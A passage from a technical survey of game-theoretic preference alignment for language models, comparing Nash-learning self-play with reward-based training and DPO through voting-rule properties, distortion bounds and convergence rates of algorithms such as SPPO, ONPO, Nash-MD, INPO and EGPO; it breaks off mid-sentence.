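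A good response from a language model may be much rarer than one in ten. Suppose one response beats all others every time, the others tie with each other, and the reference policy produces the winner once in a million tries. At β = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium produces it about once in 6,700 tries, so a policy that always produces it beats the equilibrium in almost every comparison. The equilibrium produces this response most of the time only if β is below about 0.036. Some algorithms avoid the problem by reaching the unpenalised equilibrium (see "When does the final policy itself converge?").

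### How the targets differ when Bradley-Terry holds

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward beats every other response. Without a penalty, the Nash policy and the reward-maximising policy therefore both give that response every time.

With a penalty, DPO's target weights the reference policy by exp(reward/β), and the game's target weights it by exp(win rate/β). A higher reward means a higher win rate against any policy, so both targets favour the responses in the same order, but with different odds. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards 4, 2 and 0. At β = 0.1, DPO's target favours the first over the second by about 485 million to 1, and the second over the third by the same odds. The game's target favours the first over the second by 44 to 1, and the second over the third by only 3 to 1.

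Changing β cannot make the two targets match. With β = 0.53, DPO's target also makes the best response 44 times as likely as the second-best, but it makes the second-best 44 times as likely as the worst too. The game's target nearly always gives the best response, and against that response the other two win 12% and 2% of the time. These win rates are close together, so the game barely distinguishes between the two.

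Munos and colleagues show that when the choice of policy is restricted, maximising average reward and maximising win rate can lead to different policies. In their example, three responses have rewards ln 9, ln 2 and 0, and the policy must give the worst response exactly twice as often as the best. Mixing only the best and worst responses gives the highest average reward, 0.73, but a policy that always gives the middle response, with an average reward of 0.69, beats that mixture 50.5% of the time.

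*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards, like win rates, lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, DPO's target, like the equilibrium, can raise or lower a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β), so neither drops a response entirely. If rewards can be larger, these limits hold only for the equilibrium.

### The Nash policy as a voting rule

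When raters disagree, training one model on their votes resembles an election in which the responses are the candidates. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Nash policy is a maximal lottery, a randomised voting rule known since the 1960s. The paper also cites a theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions, which no deterministic rule can meet. The Nash policy matches a maximal lottery only if indifferent raters choose at random. If they tend to pick the first response they see, the order of the responses has to be randomised.

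Reward-based training corresponds to a different rule. With unlimited data and uniformly sampled pairs, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate, which is the Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five voters. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has the highest Borda count, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Removing green makes blue the Borda winner, even though no voter ranks green first.

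They simulated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. The model trained with a reward nearly always answered red, while the one trained by self-play nearly always answered blue. When preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time, and the reward-trained model settled on one arbitrary colour.

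The experiment confirms the theory in a case simple enough to work out by hand, but it doesn't show that blue is the better answer. Every voter ranks red first or second, while two in five rank blue last.

### Which responses the Nash policy rules out

If no Condorcet winner exists, a weaker requirement is that the policy only give responses from the Smith set, the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it by majority vote. In the cycle, the set is A, B and C, and a fourth response that lost to all three would be outside it. A method is Smith consistent if its policy always meets this requirement. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that the unpenalised preference game is Smith consistent, assuming that no two responses tie.

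The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a Nash policy gave some responses from inside the set and some from outside. A rival policy could give only the inside responses, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. It would win half the time against the inside part and more than half against the outside part, so it would beat the Nash policy, which no policy can do. If the Nash policy gave only outside responses, any member of the set would beat it.

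Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which other payoffs would work. They replace the win rate t with Ψ(t), for some function Ψ that is continuous at 1/2. Again assuming no ties, they prove that the game is Smith consistent if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2.

Both the win rate t and its log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) meet this condition. For the equilibrium to select the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, the payoff only has to satisfy Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2 and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

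A trained preference model only approximates the true win rates. The game still finds the Condorcet winner if the model gets the majority right for every pair, even if it estimates a win rate of 0.75 as 0.6 or 0.9. For Smith consistency, the model's predictions for the two directions of a comparison must also sum to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

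With a KL penalty, Smith consistency fails in the strict sense, because the regularised equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. Without the penalty, the guarantee holds but doesn't depend on the size of the winning margin. If one response beats each rival in 51% of comparisons, it is the only member of the Smith set, and the Nash policy always produces it.

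### Matching preferences instead of winning

One alternative is the preference-matching policy, which gives each response as often as people favour it. For Bradley-Terry preferences, each response's probability is proportional to exp(r(x,y)). If 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, the policy gives that response 51% of the time.

Shi and colleagues prove that no single simple payoff makes this policy the unique equilibrium for every full-support target. A simple payoff here is a constant when both players give the same response, and otherwise a smooth function of the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities. Neither the constant nor the function may depend on the target policy or the number of possible responses. The result therefore rules out every smooth function Ψ of the win rate.

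The impossibility result no longer holds if the payoff can depend on n, the number of possible responses. Shi and colleagues give a payoff that works, but for free text n is astronomically large and nobody knows its value.

The theorem covers games without a penalty. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the penalised reward objective yields the preference-matching policy exactly, as its closed form shows. The penalised game can also come close to preference matching. With two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.25, a response that wins 51% of comparisons gets a probability of 51%, and one that wins 75% gets 73%. At β = 0.1, the response that wins 75% gets 92%. So the penalty weakens the 50% guarantee but also prevents the policy from collapsing to a single response.

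### Average utility and distortion

A win rate counts how many people prefer a response but not how much they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this costs in average utility. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y′))). Each user therefore follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the population as a whole need not. The constant κ, which they call β, sets how reliably users pick the response they like more. (It has nothing to do with the KL weight.)

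The distortion of a method is the best average utility that any policy within a given KL distance of the reference policy can achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. It is a worst case over populations, with unlimited comparisons and a tabular policy. The results depend on the constant

D(κ) = κ / (4σ(κ) − 2),

which is close to 1 for small κ and to κ/2 for large κ.

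| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D(κ) | At least D(κ) |
| Nash learning | D(κ) | D(κ) |
| Reward-based training and DPO | More than D(κ), at most D(κ)² | Can grow exponentially in κ |

If a user choosing between responses with utilities 1 and 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and D(κ) is 2.34. The Nash policy then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The corresponding upper bound for reward-based training without a KL limit is D(κ)² = 5.5.

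The proof for Nash learning builds on the 50% guarantee. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(κ(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ κ(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2)/κ.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and κ. Let u be a user's utility for a response from the Nash policy and v the utility for one from the best policy. Averaging over users and responses turns the left-hand side into the Nash policy's margin over the best policy, which is never negative. If U and U* are the average utilities of the Nash and best policies, then U/4 ≥ ℓU*, so U*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D(κ). The same bound holds under a KL limit, as long as the limit applies to both players in the game.

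No method can do better with one comparison per user, because very different populations can produce the same votes. At κ = 4.6, suppose that 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pair of responses then splits the vote 50:50, so no method can tell from the votes which response is special, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other. With several comparisons per user, the same bound holds for any method that, when one response loses to every other, chooses that response no more often than a uniformly random choice would.

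The exponential result for reward-based training comes from a mismatch between the pairs that raters see and the responses that the policy can give. In a numerical version of the construction, again with κ = 4.6, 95% of users value a popular response at 1, a tolerable one at 0.22 and a niche one at 0. The other 5% value only the niche response, at 1. Raters mostly compare the tolerable and niche responses with the popular one. The niche response beats the popular one 5.9% of the time and the tolerable response beats it 5.1% of the time, so the niche response gets the higher fitted reward.

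If the reference policy almost never gives the popular response, the KL limit prevents the trained policy from favouring it, and reward-based training picks the niche response, whose average utility is 0.05, compared with 0.21 for the tolerable one. Raters choose the tolerable response over the niche one about 70% of the time, and the game uses that win rate.

DPO has the same distortion in this setting, because it is equivalent to reward-based training for tabular policies. If the two responses in each pair are not sampled independently, both methods can have unbounded distortion at any κ. But Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, so the comparison between Nash learning and DPO is least settled in a case that is common in practice.

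With finite data, the guarantee for Nash learning is also of little use for free text, because its error term grows as the least-sampled response becomes rarer. The guarantee is weaker if the game has a KL penalty instead of a fixed KL limit, because it then compares the policy only with policies no further from the reference than itself. Gölz and colleagues note that by that standard, a method that always returned the reference policy would have a distortion of 1, the best possible value.

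### What happens to the minority?

If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another, the Nash policy always gives the first. It meets the 50% guarantee, but nearly half of users never get the response they prefer. A bound on average utility doesn't rule this out, because the majority's gains can offset the minority's losses.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy can reflect diverse preferences better than reward-based training. In their cycle with three types of people, if one type makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the Nash policy gives two of the responses 35% of the time each and the third 30%. Reward-based training gives the same response every time, and a slight change in the shares can change which response that is. But this argument applies only when preferences form a cycle. In the 51:49 case, both approaches give the majority's choice.

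Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose showing each user k responses and letting the user choose. They prove that the best possible guarantee is a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any rival that gives one response, which is the familiar 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 9. Sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy doesn't achieve this. In the 51:49 case, the Nash policy gives the same response k times and still loses with 49% of users to a rival that gives the other response. With k = 2, a policy that chose between the two responses at random would lose to that rival only 12% of the time.

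To reach the optimum, the paper defines a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one response, and its payoff is the probability that a random user likes that response best. When all players use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). No player gains by switching at a symmetric equilibrium so, as in the earlier two-line proof, a rival facing k samples from the equilibrium policy wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

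The result holds if each user ranks the responses, and also for some models of noisy choice. It implies that any response that more than 1/(k + 1) of users like best must sometimes appear. It does not guarantee this for smaller groups. Users also have to read k answers or rely on another model to choose for them.

A model that knows something about its users can also give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that takes group membership into account. Groups may overlap, so a user can belong to several. With enough data, the policy's distortion is at most D(κ) within every group, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. This needs only one comparison per user, and the number of comparisons grows logarithmically with the number of groups and inversely with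 the share of the smallest. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. (The alternative of optimising for the worst-off group comes up in "What is guaranteed when the adversary controls the reward, the user group or the data?")

In a test on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The model has to be given each user's groups when it answers, and the designers have to name those groups in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover a minority they haven't named.

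## How fast does self-play approach equilibrium on average?

The earliest guarantees for the preference game assume that the algorithm has access to exact win rates, and they bound the number of updates needed to approach equilibrium. They apply to the mixture of all the policies produced during training.

The basic algorithm is mirror descent in self-play, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge. It starts from some policy π_1 and updates the probability of every response y by

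π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t,

where Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. (Each prompt is a separate game, so the formulas here leave out x.) With η = 0.1, a response that beats the current policy 75% of the time gains about 5% per round on one that beats it 25% of the time.

### From regret to the duality gap

Regret measures how much better the best fixed policy would have done, in hindsight, against the same sequence of opponents. In self-play the opponents are the algorithm's own policies, so

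Reg(T) = max over π of Σ [P(π ≻ π_t) − P(π_t ≻ π_t)],

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T. The second term is always 1/2.

Now let π̄ be the mixture that picks one of the T policies at random for each prompt. The win rate of π against π̄ is the average of its win rates against π_1 to π_T. Dividing the regret by T therefore gives

Reg(T)/T = max over π of P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2.

The average regret Reg(T)/T is the best opponent's margin over the mixture π̄, and the duality gap is twice that margin, so gap(π̄) = 2 Reg(T)/T. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, its average policy therefore approaches equilibrium.

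The traditional way to solve a game is to run two learners against each other. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one learner is enough for the preference game. If both learners start from the same policy and follow the same rule, each response has the same win rate against either opponent, so both learners make the same update. By induction, they stay identical in every round, and a single model can play both sides.

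### Where the 1/√T comes from

To bound the regret of the multiplicative update, suppose there are N responses and π_1 is uniform. Taking logarithms of the update for one response y and adding up T rounds gives

ln(π_{T+1}(y)/π_1(y)) = η Σ P(y ≻ π_t) − Σ ln Z_t.

The left-hand side is at most ln N, because a probability that starts at 1/N cannot rise above 1. Z_t is the average of exp(η × win rate) over responses from π_t. Those win rates average 1/2 and lie between 0 and 1, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives ln Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging,

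Σ P(y ≻ π_t) − T/2 ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

This holds for every response and hence for every policy, so the right-hand side bounds the regret. A small η makes the first term large, because the policy takes a long time to leave its starting point. A large η makes the second term large, because the policy overreacts to its latest opponent. The best choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

gap(π̄) ≤ √(2 ln N / T).

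With 1,000 responses, a gap of 0.05 takes about 5,500 rounds at η = 0.1. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds, while going from a thousand responses to a million only doubles the number. But for free text, ln N is large, where N is the number of possible responses. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, ln N is about 1,150, and the bound for a gap of 0.05 rises to about 920,000 rounds.

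Language models don't start from a uniform policy. For a general initial policy π_1, the rival's KL divergence from π_1 replaces ln N, so the average policy becomes hard to beat sooner when the rival resembles the initial model.

### SPO, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization

A neural network can't store a separate probability for every response, so it can only approximate the update. Three algorithms from 2024 approximate it in different ways.

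Swamy and colleagues call their algorithm SPO. Their main theorem covers any no-regret algorithm and gives the bound 2 Reg(T)/T derived above. For tasks with H steps, |A| possible actions at each step and payoffs from −1 to 1, they prove a bound of 8H√(ln|A|/T), assuming a tabular policy and exact updates. The theorem doesn't cover the practical version, which uses each response's win rate as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

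They also prove a faster rate for an easy case. If one option beats every other by more than a margin Δ, and no other pair has a margin larger than Δ, the gap of the average shrinks like N/(ΔT), up to logarithmic factors. This bound falls faster with T, but it has N in place of ln N.

SPPO turns the update into a regression. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sample responses from π_t and choose the next policy π to minimise the average of

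( ln(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η P(y ≻ π_t) + ln Z_t )².

Their theorem assumes that the policy class contains the exact update and that the regression finds it, so it does not cover inexact regression. Under this assumption the error is zero, and a 1999 result of Freund and Schapire gives a gap of order 1/√T for the mixture.

In practice SPPO also replaces ln Z_t with η/2. At η = 0.1 this makes little difference, because ln Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. But the experiments used an η of about 1,000. One exact update at that step size would multiply the odds of one response over another by about 22,000 for every percentage point by which its win rate is higher. Wu and colleagues calculate that ln Z_t is then close to η, twice the value they use, if the responses have a strict ranking.

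Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, avoid Z_t by comparing pairs of responses, so it cancels as in DPO. They fit the difference between two responses' log-ratios, divided by η, to the difference between their win rates against π_t. Their theorem bounds the squared total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences in probability) between the policy learned in a single round and the exact update. With n pairs, the bound is of order C log|Π|/n, where C is a concentrability coefficient. The theorem assumes realisability and bounded log-ratios.

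For convergence over many rounds, Rosset and colleagues refer to the proof for SPO. They expect, but don't prove, that the errors from each round add to its bound. The derivation above suggests that this is optimistic. If each update gets ln π(y) wrong by δ, the bound on the opponent's margin grows by δ/η, which is 10δ at η = 0.1. Such errors barely change the total variation distance when y is rare. A regression that wrongly cuts a response's probability from 0.001 to zero changes the distance by only 0.001, but no later multiplicative update can make that probability positive again.

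They also show that each exact update beats the policy before it, with a win rate of at least 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η. But when preferences form a cycle, every policy can beat its predecessor forever without getting closer to equilibrium.

### Predicting the next payoff

The 1/√T rate holds even if the opponent chooses the worst possible policies for the learner. In self-play, the opponent is the learner's own policy, which changes slowly, so the last round's win rates are a good forecast of the next round's. Optimistic methods use this forecast, and *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) shows that they can reach a rate of (log T)/T in two-player games.

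Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, brought it to language models with an algorithm called ONPO. Write r_t(y) for the win rate P(y ≻ π_t). ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy π′ and makes two updates per round:

π_t(y) ∝ π′_t(y) exp(η r_{t−1}(y)), then π′_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_t(y) exp(η r_t(y)).

The first update acts on the forecast, and the second records what actually happened. The auxiliary policy can be eliminated, which leaves the one-line form given by Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*:

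π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η (2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y))).

If a response's win rate has just fallen from 0.6 to 0.5, the optimistic update treats it as 0.4.

The faster rate follows from an inequality that *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015) made central to the analysis of such methods. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, it is

Reg(T) ≤ D/η + η Σ ‖r_t − r_{t−1}‖² − (1/(4η)) Σ ‖π_t − π_{t−1}‖².

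D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one. It equals ln N when the initial policy is uniform. The first norm is the largest change in any response's win rate, and the second is the sum of all changes in probability. In self-play, win rates change only because the policy does, so the first norm is never larger than the second. If η is at most 1/2, the negative terms cancel the forecast errors from the second round on. The remainder doesn't grow with T, so the average policy's gap shrinks like 1/T. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) describes this as the optimal rate for averages.

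The paper states the bound as 4√D/T, but its proof supports that constant only when D is at most 1/4. This excludes a uniform start over even two responses, for which D is ln 2. For larger D, the same proof gives (4D + 1)/T. With 1,000 responses, reaching a gap of 0.05 then takes about 570 rounds instead of 5,500, and reaching a gap of 0.005 takes 5,700 instead of 550,000. Each round fits two policies, but both use the same batch of comparisons.

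The cancellation fails if the game includes a KL penalty towards the reference policy, because the payoffs then contain log-probabilities, which can change much faster than win rates. ONPO therefore drops the penalty, which Zhang and colleagues argue is unnecessary because each update already stays close to the previous policy. But nothing limits the total drift over many updates, as with DPO when the reference policy moves every round.

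### The average settles while the policy spirals outward

The 0.75 cycle of A, B and C shows that a guarantee for the average iterate need not hold for the individual iterates. The table shows the plain multiplicative update starting from the 80/10/10 policy, with a large step size (η = 4) so that the pattern appears quickly.

| Round | Current policy (A, B, C) | Its gap | Average so far (A, B, C) | Its gap |
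|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.35 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 94%, 6%, 0% | 0.44 | 31%, 38%, 31% | 0.04 |
| 100 | over 99% A | 0.50 | 32%, 36%, 32% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | over 99% C | 0.50 | 35%, 33%, 32% | 0.01 |

The policy moves from A to C to B and back to A in about 20 rounds, and each later cycle takes longer. By round 1,000 it gives the same response for about 55 rounds before it switches. The average is close to uniform only because these long runs balance out.

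A smaller step size η slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it. The KL divergence of the uniform policy from π_t grows by exactly ln Z_t − η/2 in each round, which is positive unless the policy is already at equilibrium or always gives the same response. This growth is at most η²/8 per round, so it vanishes only as η approaches zero. Even then, the policy may not converge. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) describes a simple two-player game in which the players' strategies follow closed loops while their time averages converge to the equilibrium.

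Swamy and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot. Under their preference rule, a final position loses to one slightly further round a circle, so the equilibrium spreads the robot's final positions evenly over all directions. During training the robot swept round in full circles, favouring a particular direction at any one time, but its positions over the whole run matched the equilibrium.

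### Why nobody deploys the average

Using the mixture means storing every policy from training. An eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 5,500 copies would need 88 terabytes, and even ONPO's 570 would need about 9 terabytes. Every copy would also have to be available to generate responses. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive, and Rosset and colleagues call it unrealistic. The finite-time guarantee for self-play in Cai and Zheng's game with k + 1 players also requires storing past policies.

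Swamy and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the policy class is convex and so contains the mixture, which isn't true of neural networks. One could train a new model on the responses self-play has already generated across all rounds, but none of these theorems covers the error this would add.

In practice, ONPO returns the final policy, while the practical versions of SPO and Direct Nash Optimization return whichever policy did best on validation data. The averaged bounds cover neither choice. In the cycle, the best of the first 20 policies has a gap of 0.18, more than four times that of their average. Waiting longer doesn't help, because once one of the three responses has nearly vanished the gap cannot fall much below 1/6. (In the conference version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues add a guarantee for ONPO's final policy; see "When does the final policy itself converge?")

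The average policy is usable if the game is small enough to solve separately for each prompt. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) draw N responses from a fixed language model, compare every pair with a preference model, and run optimistic self-play over those N responses. The average policy is a list of N probabilities. The authors bound its gap by five times the preference model's error times the worst coverage of any policy. For the 80/10/10 policy that coverage is 10, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.5. For free text the coverage is extremely large.

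## When does the final policy itself converge?

When preferences form a cycle, the final policy of the plain multiplicative update spirals away from the equilibrium. Researchers have turned the spiral inward by adding the KL penalty to the game, by making each update anticipate the next one, or by doing both. Their theorems, like those for averages, assume exact win rates and a tabular policy. ("Do the rates survive neural networks and noisy gradients?" drops these assumptions.)

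### What the KL penalty does to the spiral

In the penalised game, mirror descent raises or lowers the probability of each response according to

F(y) = P(y ≻ π) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

the response's win rate minus a charge for how far the policy has already raised its probability. At the regularised equilibrium π_β, F is the same for every response, so the policy stops moving.

Suppose the steps are so small that the policy moves smoothly. Per unit of step size, the error KL(π_β ‖ π) then changes by

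−β [ KL(π_β ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π_β) ].

The win rates cancel because their contribution is P(π_β ≻ π) + P(π ≻ π_β) − P(π ≻ π) − P(π_β ≻ π_β) = 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. They therefore move the policy around the equilibrium, neither towards it nor away from it. Without a penalty, the error stays constant and the policy travels in closed loops. The penalty, unlike the linear win rate, is curved, and this curvature makes the error fall at a rate of at least β.

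Because real steps have a finite size, each one overshoots the loop a little. The overshoot is of order η² per round and the penalty's inward pull is of order ηβ, so the pull outweighs the overshoot only if η is small enough relative to β. In the 0.75 cycle with a uniform reference policy, one round near the equilibrium multiplies the KL error by about (1 − ηβ)² + η²/48. At η = 4, the step size at which the plain update spiralled outward quickly, this factor is 1.33 with no penalty and 1.25 with β = 0.01. With β = 0.1 it is 0.69, and the policy converges.

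### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proved a final-policy guarantee for an algorithm they call Nash-MD. Each round first mixes the current policy with the reference policy by averaging their log-probabilities:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

It then takes a multiplicative step that starts from the mixture and also uses the mixture as the opponent:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t)).

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game starts from the same mixture, but takes its win rates against π_t. The change of opponent makes for a short proof, which combines three inequalities. By the calculation that bounded the regret of the plain update, the multiplicative step gives

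KL(π_β ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_β ‖ m_t) − η [P(π_β ≻ m_t) − 1/2] + η²/8.

From the definition of the mixture,

KL(π_β ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ π_t) + ηβ [KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)].

And because π_β is the regularised equilibrium, no opponent, including m_t, can push its penalised payoff below 1/2:

P(π_β ≻ m_t) − 1/2 ≥ β [KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)].

When we put these together, the brackets containing π_ref cancel. Writing K_t for KL(π_β ‖ π_t), what remains is

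K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ) K_t + η²/8.

Munos and colleagues state this with 2η² as the last term, which is looser but leads to the same rate. With a fixed step size, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor, which is 2η/β in their version. To remove the floor, they let the step size shrink as η_t = 2/(β(t+2)), which turns the recursion into

K_{t+1} ≤ t/(t+2) · K_t + 8/(β²(t+2)²).

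Now suppose K_t is at most 8/(β²(t+1)). Then K_{t+1} is at most 8/(β²(t+2)) times [t/(t+1) + 1/(t+2)], and the bracket is less than one, so the bound carries over to the next round. The induction starts without any condition on the initial policy, because in round 0 the product ηβ equals 1 and the mixture is simply the reference policy. The result is

KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T+1)).

This bound does not depend on the number of responses or the probability of the rarest one. Munos and colleagues contrast it with the guarantee for MTPO, a multi-turn dialogue method that uses the ordinary mirror-descent opponent. MTPO's convergence speed depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for free text.

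However, the factor 1/β² makes the required number of rounds large when β is small. At β = 0.1, reaching a KL error of 0.01 takes 80,000 rounds by the stated bound, or 5,000 with η²/8 in the recursion. That error guarantees a win rate against any opponent within 0.07 of the equilibrium policy's.

### INPO and MPO

INPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed before ONPO, applies ordinary mirror descent to the penalised game. It finds each new policy π by regression on votes. Let

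h(y) = log π(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y) − (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y).

INPO samples pairs of responses from π_t, labels the winner of each pair, and fits h(winner) − h(loser) to η/2. Each response is compared with others drawn from π_t, so its results average out to its win rate against π_t, and the best fit is exactly the mirror-descent step. INPO therefore does not need to estimate win rates separately.

INPO's original guarantee is a rate of 1/T for the final policy, on the assumption that no policy met in training strays far from the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption and that it isn't easy to enforce. For exact updates we can in fact check it by hand. Take the log-ratio log(π_t/π_ref) and compare it between any two responses. Each round multiplies the existing difference by 1 − ηβ and adds at most η, so a run that starts from the reference policy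 never builds up a difference above 1/β. The objection matters when the regression is inexact. (INPO's trouble with exploration comes up in "How many new comparisons are needed when the model gathers its own data?")

The 1/T rate also turned out to be pessimistic. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, prove that the same update converges linearly, without any assumption about ratios. For any step size up to β/(β² + 0.5),

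KL(π_β ‖ π_{T+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ/2)^T KL(π_β ‖ π_ref).

At β = 0.1, the largest permitted step size is about 0.2 and the error shrinks by 1% per round, so cutting it by a factor of 100 takes about 470 rounds. At β = 0.01, the same reduction takes about 46,000 rounds. The permitted step size and the inward pull both shrink with β, so each round multiplies the error by roughly 1 − β².

Zhou and colleagues list a linear rate of (1/(1 + ηβ))^T for Wang and colleagues' magnetic preference optimisation (MPO). MPO applies the KL penalty to the new policy instead of the current one. Solving for the new policy shows that MPO with step size η makes the same update as mirror descent on the penalised game with step size η/(1 + ηβ). INPO and MPO therefore share one update in exact tabular form, and the difference between INPO's 1/T rate and MPO's linear rate comes from the analysis.

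The preferences also affect how large the steps can be. Suppose each response has a score s(y) and P(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + s(y) − s(y′). One response's advantage over another is then the same against every opponent, so a single jump to the penalised best reply reaches the equilibrium. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a last-iterate rate for mirror descent that adapts to structure in the preferences. Its step size is one over the square of a norm of the preference function, so a smaller norm permits larger steps. The paper also analyses an infinite step size, where the policy jumps to its penalised best reply each round. In the 0.75 cycle with a uniform reference policy, jumps that start near the equilibrium converge to it only if β is above 0.144.

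### EGPO's two-step update

Mirror descent overshoots because it replies to an opponent that has already moved on by the time the update takes effect. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), by Zhou and colleagues, first computes where the policy is about to go and then replies to that. Starting from the same mixture m_t as before, it sets

q_t(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), then π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ q_t)).

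The trial policy q_t serves only as an opponent. In the cycle, C looks attractive against a policy that mostly answers A. The trial policy already gives more C, which makes B look better than before, so the actual update turns towards B earlier and passes inside the spiral. Zhou and colleagues adapted the method from a 2021 algorithm by Cen, Wei and Chi for two different players, and simplified it to a single policy in self-play.

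With exact updates, they prove

KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β ‖ π_0).

EGPO's theorem can allow a larger step size η than INPO's. If the opponent were π_{t+1}, the win rates would cancel exactly, as they do for a smoothly moving policy. EGPO uses q_t as the opponent instead, which creates a mismatch proportional to how much the policy changes within the round. The proof also contains negative terms of the same kind, which offset the mismatch once η is below a constant that need not shrink with β.

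However, the theorem as stated requires η ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of responses. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.1, cutting the error by a factor of 100 then takes about 92,000 rounds. For free text, N is so large that the step size is effectively zero. The bound depends on N because the proof limits the effect of the preference table by its number of columns. But every entry in the table differs from 1/2 by at most 1/2, and if we use that fact in the same step, the proof works for η up to 1/(β + 1/2), whatever N is. At β = 0.1, the error then falls by a sixth per round, so the hundredfold reduction takes 26 rounds. At β = 0.01, it takes about 230, compared with 46,000 for mirror descent.

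Zhou and colleagues' simulations of small games with exact updates all agree with the theory. EGPO's penalised duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as linear convergence requires. Mirror descent was about as fast at larger values of β, and EGPO's lead was greatest at β = 0.01, the smallest value they describe. With a fixed step size, Nash-MD's gap levelled off above zero.

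### From the penalised game to the original one

The regularised equilibrium can lose to policies far from the reference policy, so fast convergence to it does not imply fast convergence to the Nash policy. The obvious remedy is to make β small, but this slows convergence by an amount that depends on how small β has to be.

Take a uniform reference policy over N responses. No rival's KL divergence from it exceeds ln N, so the win-rate guarantee for the regularised equilibrium implies that π_β wins at least 1/2 − β ln N of its comparisons against anyone. Its plain duality gap is therefore at most 2β ln N. If we want a final gap of ε, we can spend half of it here by choosing

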